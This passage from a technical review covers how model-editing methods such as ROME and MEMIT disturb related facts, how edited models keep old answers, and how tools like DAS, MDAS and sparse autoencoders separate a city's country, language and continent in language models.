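The graphs might still reflect meaning. A model could place Poland's language near Germany's because both are national languages of European countries, and an edit to one could then disturb the other. But the prompts for the two facts also begin with the same four words, "The official language of", and attention can carry information about these words into the vector that CLaRE reads at "Poland" or "Germany".

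### Shared meaning or shared wording

Several details suggest that wording matters. In the three lists of 50, 148 of the 150 facts come from prompts that put other words before the subject, though such prompts may also be common in the rest of the collection. The two exceptions are facts about Louis XV and Louis XVII of France. The only person in the Llama 3 list is George I of Great Britain, who appears six times. Every person in the lists for GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 has a name that ends with a country's name, which is where CLaRE reads the vector. The shared endings that made Mayakovsky and Bukovsky look alike in the first layer may still have some influence here.

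GradSim is also sensitive to wording. After Qin and colleagues edited models to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements have opposite meanings but nearly the same words, and their gradients were very similar. In Baichuan, a bilingual model, most GradSim values between facts in English and Chinese were close to zero, and edits in one language carried over poorly to the other.

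Qin and colleagues tested the effect of wording on only one fact. They phrased it in three ways and found that gradient sizes were distributed almost identically across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. But two gradients can have the same size in every layer and still point in different directions, so this result doesn't show that GradSim is independent of wording.

*Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026), which presents a method for editing many facts at once, reports that MEMIT's edits overlap with directions that many facts share. The method uses a training term to keep edits away from these directions, and removing that term made the edits less successful in a test with 1,000 edits. The shared directions may encode common phrasing or something about the meaning of the questions.

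Wording doesn't explain everything, however. In GPT-J, "The name of the award Norman Mailer won is" and "Ernest Hemingway is a citizen of" have a CLaRE score of 0.79. The prompts share no opening words and the names have different endings, but both men were American novelists. Wording alone also doesn't explain why film stars lead the list in GPT-J and countries lead it in the other two models, since many of the prompts for both groups begin with "The name of the".

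CLaRE must give a score of 1 to any two facts whose prompts begin with the same subject, whatever their relations are. For example, the vector at "Winslet" is exactly the same in "Kate Winslet is a citizen of" and "Kate Winslet is married to", because later words can't affect it. This may account for some of the pairs that Baser and colleagues found with scores between 0.95 and 1. An edit to the MLP layer at that token also acts on the same vector for both facts, so the risk of damage is real, but the score doesn't measure how the model connects citizenship with marriage.

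### A control for the prompt format

Baser and colleagues do not control for prompt format, so the graph may partly map similar sentences rather than related facts. They describe their findings as correlations and don't claim to have identified the cause. CLaRE may still be useful as a warning, since shared words may themselves cause an edit to one prompt to disturb another.

As a first check, researchers could record, without making new edits, whether the two prompts in each existing pair share a format, a subject or the last token of the subject's name. If CLaRE added little to a prediction based on these three properties, its success would come mostly from the form of the prompts. The published comparison with GradSim can't rule this out, because GradSim may depend on the same features.

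A stronger test would put the subject first in each prompt, for example "Poland's official language is" instead of "The official language of Poland is". No earlier words could then influence the vector for "Poland". Researchers would edit Germany's language using one wording and test Poland's language using both, with pairs of countries whose names end in different tokens. If the high scores and the damage remained when the subject came first, the opening words could not be the cause. If both disappeared, the original result would show only that the prompts were entangled.

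Even then, similar vectors for Germany and Poland would show only that the model represents the two countries alike. We could conclude that it also connects their languages only if editing Germany's language affected Poland's language more than Poland's capital or currency.

### What a successful prediction establishes

CLaRE's success is evidence against the simplest capacity explanation, in which facts disturb each other because random vectors happen to overlap. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in GPT-J and Llama 3, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Most pairs of facts score between 0.2 and 0.6, and the pairs at greatest risk score above 0.7, which is too high for chance overlap to produce. Some of this similarity may come from a component that all the vectors share, which researchers could remove by subtracting the average vector.

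Other versions of the capacity explanation fit the results as well as the structure explanation does. Related facts can have similar vectors even in a memory that stores each fact separately, like the one Abdulla and colleagues built. They can also have similar vectors because space is short, as in the networks of Prieto and colleagues, or because the model has learned real relations among them. In each case, similarity before an edit would predict damage afterwards.

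Testing whether similarity causes damage requires varying the similarity and measuring the effect. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) did this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, which studies how to make a model forget a whole domain of knowledge. They compared six models that differed in how separate they kept the domain to be forgotten from the domain to be retained. At the same level of forgetting, the most separated models lost about four times less of the retained knowledge under two unlearning methods and 1.3 times less under a third.

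All six models were trained on the same data, so the relations in the data alone can't have determined how much damage occurred. The result is strong evidence that shared representations cause some of the damage in unlearning. But it concerns whole domains, which are probably easier to keep apart than individual facts such as the official languages of two neighbouring countries. To run a comparable experiment on single facts, researchers could train models with different amounts of overlap between their representations of the same two facts, then edit one of the facts.

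## Edited models that still contain the old fact

An edited model can give the new answer while its weights still hold enough information to produce the old one. Some ripple effects may then come from how the edit overrides the old fact, and they would occur even in a model that stored its facts with little overlap. Experiments on attention support this explanation for part of the damage from editing, mainly in prompts that mention the edited subject.

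### Editing where the fact is not

ROME's designers used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. This method adds noise to the subject's tokens until the model no longer gives the right answer. It then copies vectors from a run without noise back into the model, a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" as the city of the Space Needle from 92% to 0.1%. The layers whose vectors restore the answer presumably carry the fact.

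Hase and colleagues tested ROME on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and found that it does not work best in the layers where tracing locates a fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. This is partly because ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing was almost as uninformative for other measures of success, and for edits that erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it.

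Hase and colleagues suggested that many layers could store the same fact, and that an edit to one layer can override the others. Later work further weakened the link between where an edit works and where the fact is stored. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that edits like ROME's should be possible in any MLP layer between two parts of a model that pass a fact along, whether or not that layer recalls it. In one example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), the best possible edits at random locations worked as well as adjusting the full model.

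*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, one fixed layer per model is close to the best choice for editing most facts. On the WikiBio dataset, edits in that layer scored 83% in GPT-2 XL and 85% in Gemma 3, compared with 69% and 68% for edits in the layer selected by causal tracing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) partly defends localization, arguing that causal tracing mostly selects the parts that extract an answer, and that edits aimed at the earlier lookup last better.

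### One mask for thousands of edits

Changing one layer can be enough to replace a model's answer, even if several layers can supply the fact. To explain this, *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) proposes that ROME and MEMIT write such a strong signal at the edited subject that later attention layers focus on it too much. The new answer then outweighs the old one, which the model still holds.

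To find out whether different edits depend on the same weights, they trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They trained the mask to make the model prefer the old answer while removing no more than about 10% of the weights and keeping the model's output close to that of the unedited model.

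For ROME, the researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 separate edits and tested it on 1,700 new ones. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on the last edited layer and tested it on another 1,000. All the models were small or older. The table gives the results for the test edits.

| Editor and model | Weights removed from the layer | Prefers old answer, no mask | Prefers old answer, with mask | Same top answer as unedited model, with mask |
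|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 0.2% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 0.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 1.7% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 7.2% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 0.2% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 0.0% | 70% | 60% |

The mask can't have memorised these answers, because its training didn't include the test facts. It also reversed ROME edits for ten relations that were absent from its training, in 77% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% for Llama 3.2. In GPT-2 XL, it repaired some of the general damage from ROME edits, which had raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5. The mask brought it down to 25.7. In Llama 3.2 after MEMIT edits, however, the mask raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5.

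Holmov and colleagues then measured how much each layer contributed to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution 35 times larger than normal, and the contributions of attention rose sharply in the layers that followed. In Llama 3.2, the rise came later, in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed most of this extra contribution from attention but left most of the later MLP layers' contributions close to those in the unedited model. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

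### What the mask leaves open

Holmov and colleagues conclude that excess attention makes these edits work. Their evidence is indirect, because the mask changes MLP weights and never corrects attention alone. In GPT-2 XL, the mask also removes the large signal at the edited layer, so the attention spikes would disappear even if they were only a by-product. A more direct test would be to restore the original attention, leave the edited matrix as it is, and see whether the old answer returns.

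The mask also deletes original weights, because ROME adds its change to the existing matrix and setting an entry to zero removes both. ROME had made large changes to only 18% of the deleted entries. Much of the mask's effect may therefore come from removing the same original weights each time, which could make it harder for the layer to send any strong signal. That would also explain why new edits failed with the mask in place. Deleting an equal number of random weights would be a useful control. Holmov and colleagues did try a simpler rule, deleting the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most, and this reversed over 90% of edits.

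Anyone who knew ROME's change could therefore subtract it and restore the original model exactly, including the old fact. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) does this approximately without access to the original weights. It splits the edited matrix into components and discards the largest ones, where the edit is concentrated.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers without changing the weights. They trained 16 vectors to place before any prompt and tested them on facts not used in training. Across GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and five editing methods, the original top answer returned for 80% of these facts, compared with 49% for a prefix of ordinary tokens. But the same approach also raised recall in unedited models by 54% relative to normal prompting, so some of the effect may be a general improvement in recall.

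A prefix also changes the key that the subject produces. If the new key overlaps less with the direction the edit responds to, the edit has less effect and the original weights supply the old value again. These recoveries are good evidence that the old information survives, but they don't establish that the model has a second copy elsewhere, because the information may survive in the edited matrix itself.

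### Excess attention and wrong answers

Excess attention to the edited subject can also corrupt answers that should stay the same. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this change in attention "attention drift" in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. In GPT-J, larger changes in attention weights after a ROME edit were associated with a higher probability of the edit's new answer on prompts where that answer was wrong.

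To test whether the drift causes the errors, they ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers, leaving the edited matrix unchanged. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% in one kind of test and by 90% in another. Attention therefore accounts for a large part of these errors.

They also developed a method to limit the drift during editing. It finds heads that attend to the edited subject more strongly than any head in the same layer did before the edit, and penalises changes in those heads while ROME searches for the new value. The edit still uses the same key in the same layer. The table shows how often each model preferred the right answer to the edit's new answer in three kinds of prompt. The last column shows the share of the drop in score that the penalty reversed, calculated from the unrounded scores.

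| Prompt | Model | Before edit | ROME | ROME with restraint | Loss undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, other attribute | GPT-J | 80% | 12% | 28% | 23% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 93% | 29% | 48% | 29% |
| | GPT-NeoX 20B | 84% | 15% | 35% | 29% |
| Other subject, after a sentence stating the edit | GPT-J | 62% | 30% | 49% | 60% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 64% | 52% | 59% | 52% |
| | GPT-NeoX 20B | 58% | 9% | 35% | 53% |
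| Other subject alone | GPT-J | 82% | 80% | 81% | 28% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 87% | 82% | 83% | 20% |
| | GPT-NeoX 20B | 81% | 73% | 74% | 16% |

Restraining attention undid more than half of the damage to other subjects when the prompt also mentioned the edited subject. The stored facts were the same in both conditions, which supports the explanation that the editing method caused this share of the damage. With the restraint, edits still carried over to paraphrased prompts in about 96% to 97% of cases, compared with 99% or more without it. With MEMIT, the restraint undid only 5% to 45% of this kind of damage.

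Most of the damage to other attributes of the same subject remained. Questions about the Eiffel Tower's city and its colour share one key, and ROME chooses the new value mostly to make the model answer "New York" to the city question. Even with normal attention, the colour question therefore retrieves a vector that strongly favours "New York". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models also give the new answer when the prompt says "is not", as Qin and colleagues had found. This damage may also come from the editing method, because a search that tested several questions about the subject might find a more selective value.

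The prompts about another subject alone are closest to what the capacity explanation predicts, because they don't mention the edited subject. On these prompts, a single edit did little damage, and the restraint undid only 16% to 28% of it. These shares are imprecise, since each score has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Overlapping keys could account for the remaining damage. Wang and colleagues made only one edit at a time, so their results don't show how much attention contributes to the damage after hundreds of edits.

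### Edits that revert when the prompt changes

Attention can also bring an old answer back. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the old one when a suitable prefix is added. For example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as US president named Joe Biden again when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

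In Llama 3 8B, ROME edits reverted in 55% of cases after a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, in 62% after repetitions of the old answer and in 38% after a question like the one about Biden. The figures for AlphaEdit were 73%, 68% and 35%. The researchers kept only test cases that had already reverted after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or a third editor, MEND, so these figures don't estimate how often edits revert in general.

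Reversions to the old answer were traced to certain attention heads in late layers, whose output favoured that answer. Switching these heads off in the ROME-edited Llama model reduced the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

The old answer may not have come from the weights, because every prefix contains or describes it. The late heads may instead copy "Biden" from the prompt. Consistent with this, the old answer ranked below the new one at the subject's position in the early layers, where the model normally looks up a fact. A prefix that named some other politician would be a good control. If the model answered with that politician, the reversion would be weak evidence that the old fact had survived the edit.

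### Copies at several depths

Two-step questions give better evidence that a model can look up the same fact in more than one place. Suppose an edit changes the Burj Khalifa's location to Spain, and someone asks where the tallest building in the world is. The model must first work out that the building is the Burj Khalifa and then look up its location. *CaKE* (2025) explains that if the model identifies the building only after the edited layer, it looks up the location in later layers that still contain the old fact. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) likewise reports that edited versions of GPT-J tend to give the old answer to such questions.

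Redundant storage therefore makes facts less entangled in a case where they should change together. The direct question and the two-step question depend on different copies of the fact, so editing one copy leaves the other unchanged. The ripple effect would be missing even in a model with plenty of space.

Redundancy can also increase unwanted entanglement, because copies take up capacity. Suppose ten linear memories, each with 1,000 dimensions, hold 20,000 facts in total. If they store each fact once, each memory holds 2,000 facts, and the total squared interference from an average ROME edit is 2,000/1,000 − 1 = 1. If they store each fact in five memories, each memory holds 10,000 facts, and the same correction made in one memory raises the total to 9. Dividing the correction equally among the five copies would reduce this to about 1.8 if the disturbances in different memories were independent.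 Real layers are not independent linear memories, but the example shows that the effect of redundancy depends on how an editor distributes a correction among the copies.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) proposes writing the same edit into many layers, from the 5th to the 20th, so that a lookup at any of these depths finds the new fact. The method calculates each layer's edit as if no other layer were changing, then combines the edited layers. Each layer therefore receives a full correction instead of a share of one. This should help with two-step questions, but it probably disturbs other facts more than a divided correction would.

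## Separating a city's country, language and continent

To find out how a model represents a city's attributes, researchers can replace part of a single activation vector while the model processes a prompt. Unlike an edit to the weights, this doesn't affect later prompts. If they can replace the part that determines the country without changing the language, the two attributes are separable at that point in the model. In small and older models, such experiments separated continent from language but were much less successful at separating country from language. The results also depend on how flexible the tool is, since one with unlimited flexibility can separate almost anything.

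### Swapping part of Paris for part of Tokyo

While a model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the vector at "Paris" holds several of the city's attributes. An interchange intervention replaces part of this vector with the matching part from another prompt. A researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the vector at "Tokyo", then runs the Paris prompt and swaps in the chosen part of Tokyo's vector. If the model now answers "Asia" instead of "Europe", the swapped part affects the model's answer about the continent. To check whether it also affects the answer about language, the researcher makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak". If it doesn't, the model should still answer "French".

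Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark from such swaps. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, a small and old model by present standards, on 2,800 entities whose attributes it recalled reliably, including 800 cities.

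They gave each attribute two scores. Cause is the share of swaps that change the attribute to the other entity's value, such as Paris's continent to "Asia". Iso, short for isolation, is the share of swaps that leave another attribute as it was, averaged over all the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

A perfect tool would score 100%, and a swap that changed nothing would score about 50%, because its Cause would be near 0% and its Iso near 100% for entities with different attributes. The average can also be high when two attributes are completely entangled. If swapping the country always changed both the country and the language but left the other four attributes alone, Cause would be 100% and Iso would be 80%, because language is one of the five attributes that should stay the same. The country would score 90%.

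### Learning which directions to swap

The main difficulty is finding the part of the vector to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace, a set of k perpendicular directions, and swaps only what lies along them. If the rows of W are these directions, each of length one, the new vector is

h′ = h(Paris) + WᵀW (h(Tokyo) − h(Paris)).

DAS starts with random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until the swap makes the model give Tokyo's value for the chosen attribute. The model's weights stay fixed. Since this training rewards only Cause, the subspace may also carry other attributes. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second training goal, which rewards keeping Paris's values for all the other attributes. They call this version multi-task DAS, or MDAS.

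A two-dimensional example shows why changing the country can conflict with preserving the language. Suppose later layers read the country along c = (1, 0) and the language along l = (0.6, 0.8), and that Tokyo's vector minus Paris's is (1, 0.5). Both readings then differ by 1 between the cities. Swapping along c changes the country reading by the full 1 but also changes the language reading by 0.6. Swapping along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to l, leaves the language reading unchanged but changes the country reading by only 0.4.

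Yet adding (1, −0.75) to Paris's vector makes a clean swap, because it changes the country reading by exactly 1 and the language reading by 0. DAS can't make this swap because it only uses perpendicular coordinates. A featurizer, which is any map from activations to new coordinates, could use c · h and l · h as its two coordinates and swap the first without changing the second. The same method allowed a clean edit to three overlapping keys in three dimensions.

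### Results for Llama 2 7B

The table gives the Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the five kinds of entity. The first column covers entities that Huang and colleagues left out of training, and the second covers familiar entities in new prompts.

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
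| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected single dimensions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected single dimensions, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Even MDAS scores only 10 to 16 points higher than changing nothing. The scores are probably slightly too high, since each comes from the layer that did best on the test data. But the ranking somewhat supports the method explanation, because the vectors were the same in every row and changing the method alone raised the score by up to 20 points on unseen entities.

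The scores also varied by layer. In early layers, the country subspace that MDAS found did not work for unseen cities. From layer 8 its Cause was fairly high, but its Iso was only about 0.5. By layer 16, Iso had risen to 0.8 and the Disentangle score had reached its peak. Since the vector has 4,096 dimensions at every layer, width alone can't determine how entangled the attributes are. An Iso of 0.8 could mean that the country subspace always changed the language and left the other four attributes alone, or that it had smaller effects on all five.

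With DAS, swapping any city attribute also tended to change the continent and the timezone. In one case, swapping the continent changed the timezone 62% of the time. MDAS removed most of these side effects and separated language from continent. None of the five supervised methods (the last five rows of the table) separated country from language or latitude from longitude.

The first pair, country and language, fits the structure explanation, since a city's country is a good guide to its language. Latitude and longitude fit it less well, because Huang and colleagues describe them as less correlated than country with continent or country with timezone. Both have numbers as answers, though, and the model may use the same components to produce any number, just as the neurons behind two of Michael Jordan's dates overlapped in Pythia. Alternatively, the tools may have failed to find either coordinate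 in a form that generalises. At layer 7, a linear probe read the latitude of only 18% of unseen cities and the longitude of 13%, compared with 78% for country.

This failure also does not prove that any pair is inseparable, because all five methods use perpendicular coordinates and could not have found a separation like the one in the two-dimensional example. A featurizer that can use any invertible linear map would be a natural next test.

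### Should the continent change with the country?

Every city in Japan is in Asia. If a swap changes Paris's country to Japan and the model then places Paris in Asia, its two answers are consistent. Iso still counts the second answer as an error, because a perfect score requires the model to place Paris in both Japan and Europe.

RippleEdits tests whether an edited model remains coherent, so such consistent answers score well. RAVEL tests whether each attribute is represented separately in the vector, and contradictory answers are the clearest sign that it is. An Iso failure is therefore evidence of entanglement, but not necessarily of a fault in the model. The expectation is weaker for language, but "Japanese" would still be a reasonable guess for a city in Japan.

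If swapping the country also changes the continent, the swapped subspace may contain information about the continent, or later layers may compute the continent from the country. Swapping each attribute separately and checking the other would help to distinguish these causes. If later layers derive the continent, changing the country should change the continent, but changing a French city's continent from Europe to Asia should leave its country as France. If the two attributes merely share directions, changing either one should usually affect the other.

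The MDAS results suggest that the model does not need to derive the continent in later layers. Swapping the country subspace seldom changed the continent, so the vector at the city's name must already hold the continent in some separate form. Country was therefore easier to separate from continent than from language, even though its link to continent is stricter. This fits poorly with a simple version of the structure explanation, in which stronger relations in the world produce stronger entanglement in the model.

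### Features found without labels

DAS needs to know which attributes to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find a model's features without labels. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = ReLU(A(x − b) + a), x̂ = Df + b,

where each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts A, D and the constants a and b to reduce

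‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. For RAVEL, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Wikipedia sentences that mentioned the entities. To swap an attribute, they selected the relevant features with a classifier, exchanged those features between two entities and rebuilt the vector.

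Any method that separates features without labels must assume something about the data. Suppose a vector has two coordinates that vary independently, each following the same bell curve centred on zero. If we rotate the axes by any angle, the new coordinates are also independent and follow the same curve, so we cannot tell from the data alone which axes the model uses. Huang and colleagues connect the low scores of SAEs and principal components to a 2018 finding by Francesco Locatello and colleagues that separated representations are hard to learn without supervision.

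An SAE is trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute feature values, which favours having only a few features active at once. If a vector is always either (1, 0) or (0, 1), this sum is 1 along the original axes and about 1.41 along axes rotated by 45 degrees, so the penalty favours the original axes. But every city has a country, a language and a continent at the same time. Suppose the model stores "France", "French" and "Europe" along three perpendicular directions of length one. With a separate feature for each, the penalty for Paris would be 3. A single feature for all three would rebuild the vector just as well with a penalty of √3, about 1.73.

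The penalty therefore encourages an SAE to merge attributes that usually occur together, even if the model keeps them apart. Cities such as Geneva, which is French-speaking but in Switzerland, are evidence against merging. However, there are few of them, and a large dictionary can hold a separate feature for each common combination. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, note that classical proofs of when sparse methods recover the true features typically assume that features occur independently and overlap little. A city's attributes clearly violate the first assumption.

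### Sparse autoencoders on city facts

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) compared how well four publicly available SAEs could be used to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse. For each SAE, they trained a mask to select which features to swap. They did the same with the single dimensions of the residual stream, which they call neurons, and used DAS as an upper reference point. GPT-2 Small correctly recalled both attributes for only 40 cities with one-token names.

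DAS scored about 95% and the single dimensions about 70%. The best SAE, from OpenAI, also scored about 70%, while the other three scored between 39% and 64% in the two layers for which the paper gives full results. These three scored lower partly because they rebuild the city's vector imperfectly. In layer 1, replacing the vector with the version rebuilt by one of them, without swapping anything, left the model with only about half of its knowledge of the cities. With OpenAI's SAE, the model kept 95%.

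The 70% for single dimensions may not reflect any separation. The mask swapped 89% of the dimensions to change the country in layer 1, after which the country was right in 96% of cases but the continent in only 46%. It swapped 12% of the dimensions to change the continent, with almost the same results (97% for country and 48% for continent). Swapping everything in the first case and nothing in the second would give this pattern if nearly half of the city pairs shared a continent, which is plausible for a small set of famous cities. OpenAI's SAE had nearly the same pattern.

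DAS did control both attributes, with accuracy above 90% for each. However, the test pairs contained the same 40 cities as the training pairs. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 dimensions, far more than the number of cities, so DAS may have learned a solution that works only for those cities.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its benchmark includes a version of RAVEL with three city attributes. Half of the test questions ask about the swapped attribute, so changing nothing again scores about 50%. The table gives the average score over all layers, with the best layer in brackets.

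| Model | Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| | Single dimensions | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| | SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| | Principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) |
| | Whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| | Single dimensions | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
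| | SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| | Principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| | Whole vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

SAE features did slightly better than principal components on average, but no better than single dimensions. For country, their average score was about the same as that from changing nothing. Poor feature selection is unlikely to be the main reason for these weak results, because Mueller and colleagues trained the masks for SAE features, principal components and single dimensions directly on the results of swaps. In the original RAVEL tests, a classifier had chosen the SAE features without considering whether swapping them had the intended effect.

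Continent was the easiest attribute to isolate and country the hardest in both models, although Llama's vectors have 4,096 dimensions and Gemma's have 2,304. This gives no sign that the wider model separates attributes more cleanly, but the models differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of width.

These SAEs came from general-purpose collections and were not trained for city facts, so a low score is evidence against using them ready-made for this task. DAS separated the attributes better in the same vectors, so a low SAE score does not show that they are inseparable.

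### A language subspace that carries little language

A high average can also come from a swap that does very little. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) applied MDAS to the language of cities in Llama 3.1 8B. On data left out of training, the swaps produced the intended result only 14.3% of the time. This figure is on a different scale from the Disentangle score, but it is low for a method designed to isolate attributes.

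To find out where the swaps worked, the researchers drew a graph with one point per input. They linked two inputs if swapping the language subspace between them gave the right answer in both directions. Only about 10% of pairs were linked. They then searched for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked and found two, one mostly of English-speaking cities and the other mostly of Spanish-speaking cities. Swaps between cities with different languages usually failed.

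Successful swaps between cities that share a language are weak evidence that the subspace encodes language. Replacing Chicago's language with London's should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that changed nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolated the attribute by collapsing its representation. The training objective allows this, because the easiest way to preserve the five other attributes is to change very little.

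This weakens the evidence that MDAS separates attributes in general. Some of its advantage over DAS on RAVEL may come from raising Iso while lowering Cause. The country subspace in Llama 2 had a reasonably high Cause, so it had not collapsed, but a single Disentangle score can't rule out a collapse for other attributes. Reporting Cause and Iso for every pair of attributes, using only cities that differ in both, would reveal any such collapse.

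### Neurons inside the MLP layer

The "neurons" in these comparisons are dimensions of the residual stream. They have no special status in the network's design, because rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour essentially the same. In an MLP layer, however, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the layer computes. In ROME's terms, these MLP neurons are the coordinates of a fact's key.

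Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. They tested this mainly on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They estimated how much each neuron or feature contributed to this preference, kept the most important ones and replaced the others with their averages. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used neurons inside the MLP layers instead of the dimensions of the layers' outputs. With a better method of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, which matched the SAEs.

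Their second example is closer to factual recall. They asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced the answer, Austin, to 257 neurons. They picked out 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the state the top answer instead of the capital.

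These results weaken the case for using SAEs by default, but they don't show whether MLP neurons separate a city's attributes. A sparse basis needs few units to produce one behaviour, but those units could also affect many others. The experiment did not measure whether the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement also matter for unrelated tasks. Training and testing a mask over MLP neurons on RAVEL would allow a direct comparison with DAS.

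### Overlap between features that are active together

Whether shared directions matter depends on how often a model uses them at the same time. In September 2026, Costa and Tolooshams proposed a measure of interference that takes this into account. For two SAE features i and j, their effective interference is

I = ρ × π × M,

where ρ is the dot product of the two directions, π is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and M is the average product of their values on those inputs. Suppose one pair has an overlap of 0.5 but is active together on only 1% of inputs, while another has an overlap of 0.05 and is active together on 50%. If M is 4 for both, the first pair's effective interference is 0.02 and the second's is 0.1. The pair with one-tenth of the overlap interacts five times as much.

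The two kinds of interference can move in opposite directions. Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs with 16,384 features on activations from Pythia 160M, a very small model. In the most constrained SAEs, total overlap between features rose during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Training separated the features that were often active together and left the rest overlapping. Less constrained SAEs kept some overlap between features that were active together, and much of it was positive, so the features reinforced each other in reconstructing the vector.

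For facts, this suggests a more specific version of the capacity explanation. Unlike Paris's country and Kobe Bryant's sport, a city's country and language are both present whenever the model processes the city's name, so even a slight overlap between their directions has an effect almost every time. A network could make the directions perpendicular, or it could use the overlap. In the Wikipedia networks, "December" helped to rebuild "Christmas", and "France" might similarly contribute to "French". Using the overlap this way would make country and language hard to separate, as RAVEL found them to be.

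But this is only a possibility. Effective interference describes the features an SAE finds, which may differ from those the model uses. Costa and Tolooshams also caution that it doesn't show whether an interaction affects the model's behaviour. Effective interference might be less relevant after an edit too, because changing the weights along a rarely shared direction can damage a fact that was safe in ordinary use.

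### Why a featurizer needs limits

Better tools separated attributes more fully, but we learn very little from a tool's success if we place no limit on the function it can use. DAS allows only rotations. Mueller and colleagues allow any invertible function in their benchmark, including non-linear ones, and suggest that more complex featurizers might succeed on an arithmetic task where all their methods did badly.

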